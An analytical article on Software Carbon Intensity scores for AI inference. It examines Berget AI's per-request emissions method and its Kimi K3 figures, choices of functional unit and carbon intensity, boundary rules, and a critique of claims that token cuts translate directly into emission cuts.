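In Germany, halving the traffic raises the score by 69%, although the server's total emissions fall by 15%. The second 10,000 requests add only 404 g, or 0.04 g each. An operator with two half-empty German servers could therefore move all the work to one and switch the other off, which would cut total emissions by 37%, even including the unused machine's hardware emissions.

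Hardware makes up 76% of the Swedish score at full load. Halving the electricity used per request would cut the German score by 46% and the Swedish one by 12%. Keeping the server for seven years instead of five would cut the Swedish score by 22% and barely affect the German one.

The Swedish score is also much less certain than the German one. A 50% change in embodied emissions would change the German score by less than 4% and the Swedish score by 38%. The figure of 8 g/kWh for Sweden's carbon intensity is too low for a life-cycle figure. At 30 g/kWh, the Swedish score would be 0.020 g, and the German score would be 6.5 times as high instead of 11 times.

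### A score for every request

The two carbon intensities and the 1,000 kg per GPU come from Berget AI, a Swedish company that runs open-weight models for other organisations. Berget AI developed its method with researchers from the Stockholm Environment Institute, WattTime and Klimatkollen, a climate non-profit, and published it in October 2026. Its customers can see the emissions of each request they send.

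Berget AI's *We open source our CO₂ emissions* explains the calculation, which is based on *GPU-seconds*. A request's GPU-seconds are the number of GPUs it uses multiplied by how long it uses them, adjusted for other users on the same machine.

1. Work out how many GPUs the model needs. The software adds 20% to the size of the model's weights for the cache, then divides by the memory of one GPU.
2. Estimate how long the request occupies them. Time rises with the square root of the number of tokens, and slightly with the number of users above eight. A cached prompt takes less time.
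3. Estimate the energy from published measurements of similar models and add a share of the server's idle power. Multiply by a PUE chosen for the local climate, from about 1.15 in the Nordic countries to 1.8 or more in hot places.
4. Multiply by the grid's average carbon intensity, adjusted for the time of day.
5. Add the hardware's share at 1,000 kg per GPU over five years. Refurbished hardware counts as zero.

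Berget AI owns its servers and can meter them, but it still models the emissions it reports for each request. Each month it compares its modelled totals with the meter readings and adjusts the model, though the method gives no figure for the difference. One measured input to the model is the idle power of Nvidia's B300 GPU, which averaged 236 watts over seven days in production.

The square-root rule probably underestimates the time that long answers take. Under the rule, a request with four times as many tokens takes twice as long, but each extra output token needs another decode step.

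### Kimi K3 in four places

Berget AI applied the method to a typical request of 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens to Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model. The request uses about 4 Wh wherever it runs, so that figure must leave out the data center's energy overhead.

| Location | Carbon intensity | Emissions per request | Before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 g/kWh | 0.38 g | Unchanged |
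| Ireland | 224 g/kWh | 1.6 g | 1.2 g |
| Germany | 337 g/kWh | 2.5 g | 2.1 g |
| Texas | 333 g/kWh | 3.2 g | 3.9 g |

Hardware causes 89% of the Swedish emissions, while electricity causes 90% of the Texan ones.

The last column comes from a correction notice. Berget AI had sent journalists an early version of the announcement, then reviewed the sources for its carbon intensities and changed three of the four results on the day of release. The headline gap between Texas and Sweden fell from tenfold to 8.5-fold. *De visar utsläppen för varje AI-fråga* (Kjellén, 2026) still reported 3.9 g and a tenfold gap the next morning. If nothing else changed, the original Texas result was based on a carbon intensity of about 410 g/kWh.

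The correction matters more for the other comparisons. Texas went from 86% above Germany to 28% above it, even though Germany's grid now has the slightly higher carbon intensity. The remaining gap comes from assuming that a Texan data centre needs much more cooling. Berget AI models PUE from the climate instead of measuring it at a site, and its value of 1.8 for Texas is far above the 1.3 or less that new data centres routinely report. With a PUE of 1.2, the Texas figure would be about 2.2 g, below Germany's and less than six times Sweden's.

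However, the EPA's carbon intensity for Texas counts only direct emissions, while Ember's figure for Germany covers the full life cycle, so Texas would come out higher if both were measured the same way.

### The missing factor in the Texas figure

The inputs listed in the announcement give a total of 2.7 g, not 3.2 g. At 4 Wh, a PUE of 1.8 and 333 g/kWh, electricity accounts for 2.4 g, and hardware adds about 0.34 g.

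The time-of-day adjustment probably explains most of the gap. Berget AI raises every grid's annual intensity by 15% during the day and lowers it to 70% of the annual value at night. With the daytime factor, electricity in Texas accounts for 2.76 g and the total is 3.1 g. The remaining gap could be rounding, since a request that used 4.15 Wh would reach 3.2 g. The same factor fits Sweden, where it gives 0.042 g for electricity, or 11% of the published total.

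This reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed. Berget AI says the results are weighted by a typical day's traffic, which should include some requests at the lower night rate and bring the average factor below 1.15.

The adjustment is questionable because it applies the same daily pattern to every grid. Berget AI tells customers that moving a request to the night cuts its emissions by roughly 30%. On a grid with a lot of solar power, electricity is often cleanest around noon, so following this advice could raise emissions. In Sweden, going from the day factor to the night factor cuts electricity emissions by 39%, but this reduces the request's total emissions by only about 4%.

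### Why Kimi K3 scores thirty times higher than the example

The invented server scores 0.012 g per request in Sweden and Kimi K3 scores 0.38 g. Most of the difference comes from how much hardware each request occupies. A GPU with embodied emissions of 1,000 kg and a five-year life accounts for 6.3 mg of that per second. At that rate, 0.34 g of embodied emissions corresponds to about 53 GPU-seconds, compared with 1.4 GPU-seconds for a request to the invented server.

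Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at half a byte each, with 20% added for the cache, would take about 1.7 terabytes of memory, or six B300 GPUs.

But the 53 GPU-seconds don't fit well with the energy figure. Spreading 4 Wh over them gives an average of 270 watts per GPU, barely above the 236 watts that an idle B300 draws and far below the 1,400 watts that Wickham assumed for a related chip at full power. Either the servers had very little work, or the method allocates hardware and electricity differently. In the second case, the Swedish result is the least reliable of the four, because nearly all of it comes from hardware.

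Wickham's estimate for the same model also suggests that Berget AI's servers in Sweden are lightly loaded. At his corrected figure of 0.10 kWh per million tokens, a request of this length would use about 0.5 Wh including building overhead, compared with 4.6 Wh for Berget AI's service.

### Idle servers, old servers and training

Christian Landgren, Berget AI's chief technology officer, told Kjellén in an interview that deciding who should account for idle servers was one of the hardest parts of the work. The company divides the energy used by idle GPUs among the requests, so a request causes 43 milligrams of emissions on a shared server that is busy 70% of the time and 70 milligrams on a private one that is busy 10% of the time.

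The increase is small for a server that does a seventh of the work because the method assigns each request the same share of the hardware however busy the server is. SCI's formula instead counts the hours that a customer reserves, and the owner of a private server reserves all of them. If 35 of the 43 milligrams came from hardware, the private server's figure would be about 280 milligrams instead of 70.

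Counting refurbished hardware as zero can also leave some embodied emissions out of every score. Suppose a company buys a GPU with 1,000 kg of embodied emissions, plans to keep it for five years and sells it after three. By then it has assigned 600 kg to its own work. If the buyer counts nothing, the other 400 kg appears in no score. Counting zero does encourage reuse, which is worthwhile, but it would cut the invented server's Swedish score by 76% without changing how the server runs. SCI also requires an estimate of embodied emissions for all the hardware in the boundary, and a blanket zero probably does not meet that requirement.

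Berget AI's method leaves out training. This is consistent with SCI for AI, which counts training in the provider score, because Berget AI calculates only the consumer score. The company instead argues that developers' own training figures vary by 50% either way and would dominate the result. That reason is weaker, because the company accepts an uncertainty of 30% to 50% for embodied emissions, which account for most of its Swedish total. The method also has a narrower boundary than SCI for AI, since it excludes the user's device and the network.

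Berget AI planned to add marginal carbon intensity to its calculator in November and warned that this may significantly change the results for Sweden. If an extra kilowatt-hour there caused 400 g of emissions, for example because Sweden exported less of its clean power to its neighbours, the Kimi K3 request would cause about 2.2 g, nearly six times the published figure.

The method is most clearly useful to customers when they choose a model. On the same Swedish servers, a short question causes about 370 milligrams of emissions with Kimi K3 and 42 with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google. Both figures use the same carbon intensity and most of the same assumptions, so the ninefold ratio is more reliable than either figure. Kjellén reports that some customers who could see their emissions switched to smaller models and were satisfied with them.

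### Scores at other organisations

Most published SCI scores are for ordinary business software. The Green Software Foundation's *Baselining Software Carbon Emissions* describes how the bank UBS scored a trading platform and a store of reference data for researchers, both of which run in its own data centres. UBS used data it already had and filled the gaps with assumptions.

| Term | What UBS used |
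|---|---|
| E | Each server's maximum energy use, running all year, times the application's share of the server |
| I | A figure from the national grid where the data centre is |
| M | Manufacturers' published embodied emissions, averaged over the servers |
| R | Registered users |

Several of these choices bias the score in a known direction. Using maximum energy overstates operational emissions, since few business servers run at full load all year. UBS removed servers whose manufacturers published no embodied emissions, mostly older machines. If UBS also left them out of the energy total, the score excluded some of the least efficient equipment. The formula calls for marginal carbon intensity, but the case study doesn't specify which kind UBS used.

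Registered users are a poor functional unit. If an administrator deleted half the accounts because nobody used them, the score would double with no change in emissions. Requests or trades would reflect the work done more closely, although UBS could get the number of users straight from the application's administration page.

Accenture calculated a score of 0.025 g per API call for an application with 890,000 requests a month, according to the Green Software Foundation. That is about 22 kg a month.

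Even a simple SCI calculation can easily go wrong, as a teaching example shows. In *Transparency first*, the computer scientist Ivano Malavolta scores an invented film recommendation service that rents a virtual machine with four of a server's 32 virtual processors. Over a month, electricity accounts for 936 g of CO2e and the hardware for 3,204 g. Dividing the total by 20,000 API calls gives 0.207 g per call.

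The electricity figure is probably too low by a factor of four. It comes to 1.3 g an hour, or about 3 watts on a grid at 400 g/kWh. A rule of thumb in the same slides puts one virtual processor at 2.1 watts, so four would draw 8.4 watts. The emission factor Malavolta used therefore appears to cover only one virtual processor. Multiplying it by four raises the score to 0.35 g and electricity's share from 23% to 54%.

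SCI for AI has rarely been applied so far. The Green Software Foundation's training programme for Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens included both systems on the companies' own servers and managed cloud services. By late summer the four had designed their measurements but, according to the foundation, had not finally decided how to calculate a score.

### Tools that do the arithmetic

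The Green Software Foundation's *Impact Framework* is a free tool that calculates scores from a text file, so the user doesn't have to write a program. The file describes the application and its data, and plugins do the calculations. For the German server, the file would contain the power, PUE, carbon intensity, embodied emissions and number of requests, and a chain of plugins would perform the four steps above. Users can write their own plugins or use ones that others have published.

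The file lets an auditor see every input and rerun the calculation. Anyone with such a file for the Kimi K3 request in Texas could have found the time-of-day factor in a minute.

Amadeus, a travel technology company, built its measurement system, Carmen, on Impact Framework and donated Carmen to the Green Software Foundation in 2026. According to the foundation, Carmen calculates emissions for hundreds of applications. Servers and traffic change too often for anyone to keep that many scores current by hand, so the process has to be automated.

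The Green Software Foundation's example program for SCI for AI is a better starting point for someone who calls a commercial language model. It collects energy figures for each call through several model providers' software kits and uses a calibrated estimate when it has no measured value. The program comes with recordings of real runs, so people can try the calculation without a provider account. It also reports the cost of each request beside its emissions and projects both over a year.

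None of these tools can verify that an input is correct. Impact Framework would have accepted either 410 or 333 g/kWh for Texas, and it would have used an emission factor for one virtual processor as if it covered four.

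## Can SCI scores compare AI workloads?

The Green Software Foundation promotes SCI scores as a way to compare software. On its SCI for AI page, it promises "meaningful comparisons between different systems and approaches", and in its getting-started guide it tells teams to set targets by comparing their score with those of similar systems. The base specification, however, only has rules for comparing a system before and after a change. Such comparisons usually work, but two companies' published scores usually can't be compared, because each company chooses its own carbon intensity figure, part of its boundary and often its unit of work.

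### Per token, per request or per task

In this invented example, two language models run on the same server and receive the same 1,000-token questions. Model A gives short answers, while Model B reasons at length before answering.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens per request | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Emissions per request | 0.30 g | 0.50 g |
| Emissions per token | 0.20 mg | 0.10 mg |
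| Questions answered correctly | 40% | 90% |
| Emissions per correct answer | 0.75 g | 0.56 g |

Model A has the lower SCI score per request, and Model B has the lower score per token and per correct answer. Each company could publish an accurate score that puts its own model first.

The base standard lets the team choose its unit and suggests eleven, from an API call to a physical site. SCI for AI removes some of this freedom by fixing the token as the unit for language models, but Model B's score per token is low partly because it generates more tokens.

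ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, is stricter. It requires anyone claiming that one product beats another to compare the same function, delivered to the same quality, as Bashir and colleagues explain in their Amazon paper on training emissions. They assess five units against the standard's criteria.

| Unit | Easy to measure | Follows the computing work | Works for all media | Main weakness |
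|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Requests differ 6- to 25-fold |
| Output token | Yes | Moderately | No | Short answers can hide heavy reasoning |
| Input and output tokens | Yes | Modestly to strongly | No | The same, and input adds noise |
| Device-second | Moderately | Strongly | Yes | Means little to users and is hard to forecast |
| Value added | No | Varies | Yes | Subjective |

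A device-second is one second of work by whatever chip serves the request. Bashir and colleagues recommend it for comparisons between organisations. It suits their purpose of dividing up training emissions, but it would not work as the unit of a score for running a model. Emissions per device-second depend mostly on the chip's power draw and the grid's carbon intensity, so a model that took ten times as long to answer would score about the same.

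They also group "per task" with "per dollar" and reject both for public reports, because companies value work differently. That objection is fair for dollars but weaker for a task with a public pass mark. In the Green Software Foundation's *Beyond Watts*, a personal note from August 2026, Navveen Balani proposes one completed task at an agreed quality as the unit. His examples include a software change that passes agreed tests and a resolved customer case. Outsiders can rerun the tests, but the company decides when a customer's case is closed. Balani warns that a score can improve just because someone changed the definition of success.

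The completed task is the best of these units, but it only works with a shared set of tasks. If the questions were easy and both models got 95% right, Model A would have the lower score, at 0.32 g per correct answer against 0.53 g for Model B. The unit also has to include a time limit, since an operator can save energy by making users wait and filling larger batches.

*Position* therefore argues that token counts are comparable only at fixed quality and service targets. Its own figures show how hard it is to hold these conditions fixed. For models of around 65 billion parameters, it lists 3.5 joules per token for a standard design and 1.1 for one with a compressed cache. These figures come from separate studies, the first using batches of 8 and the second batches of 24, so batch size alone could explain some of the threefold gap.

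### Clips, seconds and scenes

SCI for AI uses a second of footage as the unit for video. The Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, gives good reasons to doubt that choice in *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a report with funding from the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify.

Most video models start with random noise and remove it in repeated passes called denoising steps. Energy rises in proportion to the number of steps, but roughly with the square of both the number of frames and the number of pixels per frame. By that rule, a ten-second clip uses four times the energy of a five-second clip, so its score per second is twice as high with the same model on the same machine. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so a 1080p clip would use about five times the energy of a 720p clip with the same number of seconds under SCI for AI.

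The Carbon Trust tried dividing by megapixel-frames (a million pixels in one frame), but the result still rose with resolution. It settled on a five-second clip at 720p, 30 frames a second and 50 denoising steps, with extra figures for 1080p and 2160p. This is a much better unit than a second of unspecified footage, but it fixes the number of steps instead of the picture quality. If a developer found a way to get the same picture in 20 steps, the score at 50 steps wouldn't show the saving.

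These estimates rest on one study of one small model, which used about 90 Wh for a 5.4-second clip at 15 frames a second. The report's case study provides a rough check. A visual effects studio's own workstations used 794 kWh to make 1,450 clips at 24 frames a second, or about 550 Wh per clip. If they lasted eight seconds, as the report assumes for the studio's cloud-generated clips, each had 2.4 times as many frames as the 90 Wh clip, and the square rule predicts about 500 Wh. The agreement could be partly luck, because the studio used different models and hardware.

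The studio generated 2,137 clips to change the background of a 53-second scene for a streaming series, about 40 clips for each finished second. On the American grid, the effects work caused an estimated 900 to 2,100 kg of CO2e, or 17 to 40 kg per finished second. Generating one second of video with the small model causes 9 to 16 g, about 2,000 times less. The scene's total also includes the artists' computers and upscaling, but most of the emissions come from generating clips. A model with a low score per clip could easily cause more emissions overall than one that gave the artists a usable clip in fewer attempts.

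The Carbon Trust used the finished scene as its unit, so it could compare AI with conventional rendering, which it put at 8,500 to 25,000 kg. The comparison is realistic because the studio had planned conventional rendering as its back-up. But the conventional figure is an estimate from similar productions, and the Carbon Trust warns against generalising. When it modelled a British studio that bought 1080p clips from American data centres, the two methods had about the same footprint.

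### One grid, four scores

The current SCI specification also lets a company choose among several carbon intensities, and that choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares two services on the invented grid used earlier. Service X uses 1 Wh per request, Service Y uses 2 Wh, and each adds 0.03 g for hardware.

| Carbon intensity | Service X | Service Y |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run marginal, 203 g/kWh | 0.23 g | 0.44 g |
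| Average, power stations only, 300 g/kWh | 0.33 g | 0.63 g |
| Average, full life cycle, 368 g/kWh | 0.40 g | 0.77 g |
| Short-run marginal, 490 g/kWh | 0.52 g | 1.01 g |

If X reports with the short-run figure and Y with the long-run one, Y's score is about 16% lower than X's, although Y uses twice the electricity. The ISO (2024) edition names only marginal intensity in its clause heading. If it allows both short-run and long-run marginal figures, it wouldn't narrow the range, because the highest and lowest figures in the table are both marginal.

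The standard requires companies to disclose how they calculated the score, but that helps only if they also publish the energy used, which the specification doesn't require. Bashir and colleagues point out that no current standard requires companies to report energy alongside carbon. If companies published energy (E), carbon intensity (I) and embodied emissions (M) separately, anyone could quickly recalculate the scores of both services using the same intensity. The missing requirement is the easiest of the standard's weaknesses to fix.

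Using a shared intensity removes the arithmetic problem, but the choice between average and marginal intensity still matters when the services run on different grids. In the earlier example of California and Ontario, the two gave opposite rankings.

### Two teams and one server

The Green Software Foundation's test is that two independent teams should get comparable scores from the published text alone. The hypothetical German server from the worked example, which handles 20,000 requests an hour, can illustrate this test. Assume the company also keeps one standby server, drawing 3 kilowatts, for every two working servers, and that users read each answer for 30 seconds on a 20-watt laptop.

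| What the team counts | Score per request |
|---|---|
| The working server only | 0.11 g |
| Plus cooling and power losses | 0.13 g |
| Plus standby servers | 0.17 g |
| Plus the electricity of users' laptops | 0.22 g |

The last figure is twice the first. The base specification only recommends counting cooling and doesn't define "significantly", so a team could argue for any of the four. ISO 14044 typically allows a process to be left out only if it accounts for less than 1% of energy or mass, so both teams would have to include everything in the table.

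Bashir and colleagues conclude that SCI for AI specifies a formula but lets whoever applies it choose the boundary and the lifetime. Their criticism of the boundary is right, but their criticism of the lifetime is weak for inference, because a consumer score excludes training and the only lifetime it depends on is the hardware's.

Other frameworks don't solve the comparison problem. The Carbon Trust compared SCI for AI with the GHG Protocol's guidance for the technology sector and with AFNOR Spec 2314, a French method for assessing AI. All three include chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling, but none requires counting emissions from constructing the data centre building. The Carbon Trust estimates that these equal 0.5% of the emissions from running the computing equipment at a typical site in Virginia, but 8% at a lightly packed one in France. Leaving out the building therefore understates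 emissions by a larger share for services on clean grids.

The Carbon Trust's boundary differs from the Foundation's, even though the Foundation's standards working group reviewed the Carbon Trust's method. The Carbon Trust leaves out users' devices and most storage and networks, and it adds a share of training emissions to each clip. Its estimate for a 5.4-second clip is 49 g if training adds 10% to inference emissions and 88 g if it adds 100%, so inference alone comes to about 44 g. A consumer score for the same clip would start from the 44 g.

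The Foundation doesn't always aim for agreement between teams. When it introduced its example program for language models, it wrote that "Multiple valid approaches to the same problem are a feature". That policy is good for teaching people how to measure but bad for a score that buyers are supposed to compare.

Makers of physical products deal with this through *product category rules*, which list the stages that every company must count for a given kind of product. The Carbon Trust wants such rules for AI video. Bashir and colleagues think a full set for training would be premature, because developers disagree about what training includes. Rules for inference should be easier to write, since existing frameworks include mostly the same equipment.

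### Clean power that doesn't count

SCI's ban on counting clean-power contracts is mostly right for comparing software, because the same program on the same server should get the same score no matter who pays for the electricity.

Without the rule, clean-power contracts can make a prompt that uses more energy look cleaner. Google's median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh and causes 0.033 g of emissions when Google's contracts are counted. A hypothetical rival's prompt that used 0.20 Wh on the same grids, with the same hardware emissions but no contracts, would cause 0.079 g, more than twice as much. If the contracts are not counted, Google's figure rises to 0.093 g, which is higher than the rival's.

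Under this rule, some real emissions cuts don't lower the score. If the owner of the German server paid for a new wind farm that matched the server's electricity use in every hour, the score would stay at 0.13 g per request. Moving the server to Sweden would lower it to 0.012 g. Yet the wind farm would probably replace some coal or gas power, while the move might just leave less Swedish power for export.

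The specification describes everything it excludes as an instrument designed to neutralise or offset emissions, but a contract that finances a new power station doesn't fit that description. The rule also treats identical solar panels differently, which is odd. A system with no connection to a regional grid uses its own emission factor, so a data centre running on private panels and batteries gets full credit for them, while one that pays for the same panels on the public grid gets none.

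A good report would leave electricity contracts out of the SCI score and describe them alongside it, including the age of the power stations and the hours the contracts cover.

### A falling score and a rising total

Emissions per request can fall while total emissions rise, as in the earlier example of the chatbot whose traffic doubled. Google cut the energy used by its median text prompt 33-fold in a year, yet the world's data centres used about 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. *Position* cites reports that China's daily token use reached about 140 trillion in March 2026, roughly 1,000 times the level of early 2024. Even if energy per token had fallen 33-fold over that period, the electricity used to process those tokens would have risen about 30-fold.

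A score can also fall because the mix of work has changed. At its original 0.43 g per question, that chatbot emits 430 kg a day answering a million questions. Adding an autocomplete feature that sends another million tiny requests a day at 0.05 g each would lower its average to 0.24 g per request but raise its daily emissions to 480 kg. Two vendors with identical technology could likewise get very different scores per request if their mixes of work differ.

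The IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, reports in *Dealing with the environmental impact of AI on advertising production* that users of one carbon calculator entered nearly 400,000 AI-generated videos in about six months. The emissions from each item were lower than most people would expect, but the scale of use still mattered.

Balani accepts the point and writes that "Absolute reduction still matters". AFNOR's method avoids the problem by measuring a whole service for a year, and the Carbon Trust asks developers to publish both a figure per clip and a total for the system. The weakness is serious for anyone who uses a score as a climate target, but it matters less to a buyer who wants to know which of two systems would do a fixed amount of work with lower emissions.

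### Scores for closed models

An SCI score is only as reliable as its energy figure, and for closed models that figure is an estimate. The makers of Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement said it took 70,000 AI-generated clips. One published estimate put the emissions at 27 tonnes, but the Carbon Trust shows that other reasonable assumptions give 2.6 tonnes. Nearly all of the gap comes from the energy per clip, 1 kWh in the first estimate and 0.09 kWh in the second. Neither team could meter the models, and the Carbon Trust received no substantive replies when it asked the leading developers for data.

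Models with no environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of use among the 20 most-used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. In its announcement of the report, the Carbon Trust describes this as 84% of AI use, but the figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the ratio between two such estimates could be wrong by a factor of four. The error is smaller when one method, such as CLEER, covers both models, because some mistakes, like a wrong PUE, would then affect both figures equally and cancel out of the ratio. A wrong guess about the size of one model would still distort the ratio.

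### Does the unknown energy per token cancel out?

The software developer Gravelle, in *Saving the World From AI... with AI!*, claims that before-and-after comparisons avoid this problem entirely. Gravelle maintains jCodeMunch, a tool that gives coding assistants summaries of a program's files so that they don't have to read the files in full. If a task uses T input tokens without the tool and T′ with it, and each token uses an unknown energy e, then

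reduction = (T × e − T′ × e) ÷ (T × e) = (T − T′) ÷ T

The e cancels, and Gravelle concludes without qualification that a tool that cuts tokens by 15% to 25% cuts the SCI for AI score by the same percentage.

The algebra is correct only if every token uses the same energy and input tokens account for all of it. Output tokens use far more energy than new input tokens, and cached input tokens use much less. An invented coding task shows how much this matters. Its energies are relative to one new input token, and the value of 30 for an output token is close to the ratio that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured on a very small model.

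| Kind of token | Tokens | Energy per token | Total energy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 900,000 | 0.1 | 90,000 | 19% |
| New input | 90,000 | 1 | 90,000 | 19% |
| Output | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 63% |

If the tool removes 20% of both kinds of input, the token count falls by almost 20%, but energy use falls by only 7.5%. If the assistant also writes 20% more output, perhaps because the summaries left out something it needed, energy use rises by 5% overall.

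A correct formula weights the cut in each kind of token by that kind's share of the original energy:

reduction = s_cached × r_cached + s_new × r_new + s_output × r_output

Here s is the share and r is the fraction removed. Gravelle is right that the overall level of energy cancels, which is useful because published levels differ so widely. The ratios between kinds of token don't cancel, and they are unknown for closed models. The formula also assumes these ratios stay fixed. Solovyeva and Castor found that shorter prompts can make each output token use less energy, so the real saving could be somewhat larger than 7.5%.

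The step from energy to the score has another mistake. Gravelle holds the hardware emissions, M, constant, so the score falls by a smaller percentage than the energy does. A 20% energy cut lowers the German server's score by 18.6% and the Swedish server's by less than 5%. The calculation also leaves out the energy that jCodeMunch itself uses, which is probably small.

A test that a community member contributed to the jCodeMunch project is better evidence than the algebra. It ran the same code-auditing task fifty times, alternating between the assistant's normal tools and jCodeMunch. The average run took 299 seconds with jCodeMunch and 318 without it, a difference of only 6%. The assistant finished 80% of the runs within the time limit with jCodeMunch and 72% without it. If the fifty runs split evenly, that is 20 finished runs against 18, which could easily be chance.

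Gravelle also estimates that the tool has avoided 9 to 27 tonnes of CO2e by saving 225 billion input tokens. That figure depends directly on the energy per token, which does not cancel out.

### Versions, models and vendors

SCI works best for comparing two versions of one service, because the baseline rule keeps the method, the boundary and the functional unit the same. A meter that reads 25% low makes both scores too low by a similar proportion, so the percentage change between them is still about right.

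Changes in traffic can distort the comparison. Halving the load on the German server raised its score by 69%, so a team that measures the old version in a busy week and the new one in a quiet week could mistake a real improvement for a failure. Running both versions at once on a random split of the traffic avoids this. The meters also have to cover everything the change affects. If a new version moves work from the GPUs to the CPUs, GPU readings alone would show a saving even if total electricity use hadn't fallen.

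A shared test bench can rank models fairly by energy per correct answer if it fixes the hardware, the tasks and the pass mark and tries several batch sizes. Converting that energy to an SCI score can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. The next table compares two hypothetical models, using the earlier figure of 6.3 mg of hardware emissions per GPU-second.

| | Faster model | Lower-energy model |
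|---|---|---|
| Energy per correct answer | 1.0 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
| GPU time per correct answer | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Score in Germany, 337 g/kWh | 0.37 g | 0.31 g |
| Score in Sweden, 8 g/kWh | 0.040 g | 0.051 g |

The lower-energy model has the lower SCI score in Germany but the higher one in Sweden, where hardware emissions make up most of the score. An operator who already owns the GPUs might reasonably ignore hardware emissions and choose the lower-energy model in both countries. A test bench should therefore publish energy and GPU time, so that readers can apply the carbon intensity of their chosen grid.

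Published SCI scores are a poor basis for choosing between AI vendors, because vendors differ in their chips, grids, traffic, measurement boundaries and customers, and outsiders can't hold any of these constant. A buyer can compare two models better by giving both the same sample of the company's own work, then counting the tasks each one finishes and the cached input, new input and output tokens it uses. The buyer can then apply one set of energy estimates and one carbon intensity to both. When each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a difference of less than about fourfold doesn't reliably show which vendor causes lower emissions.
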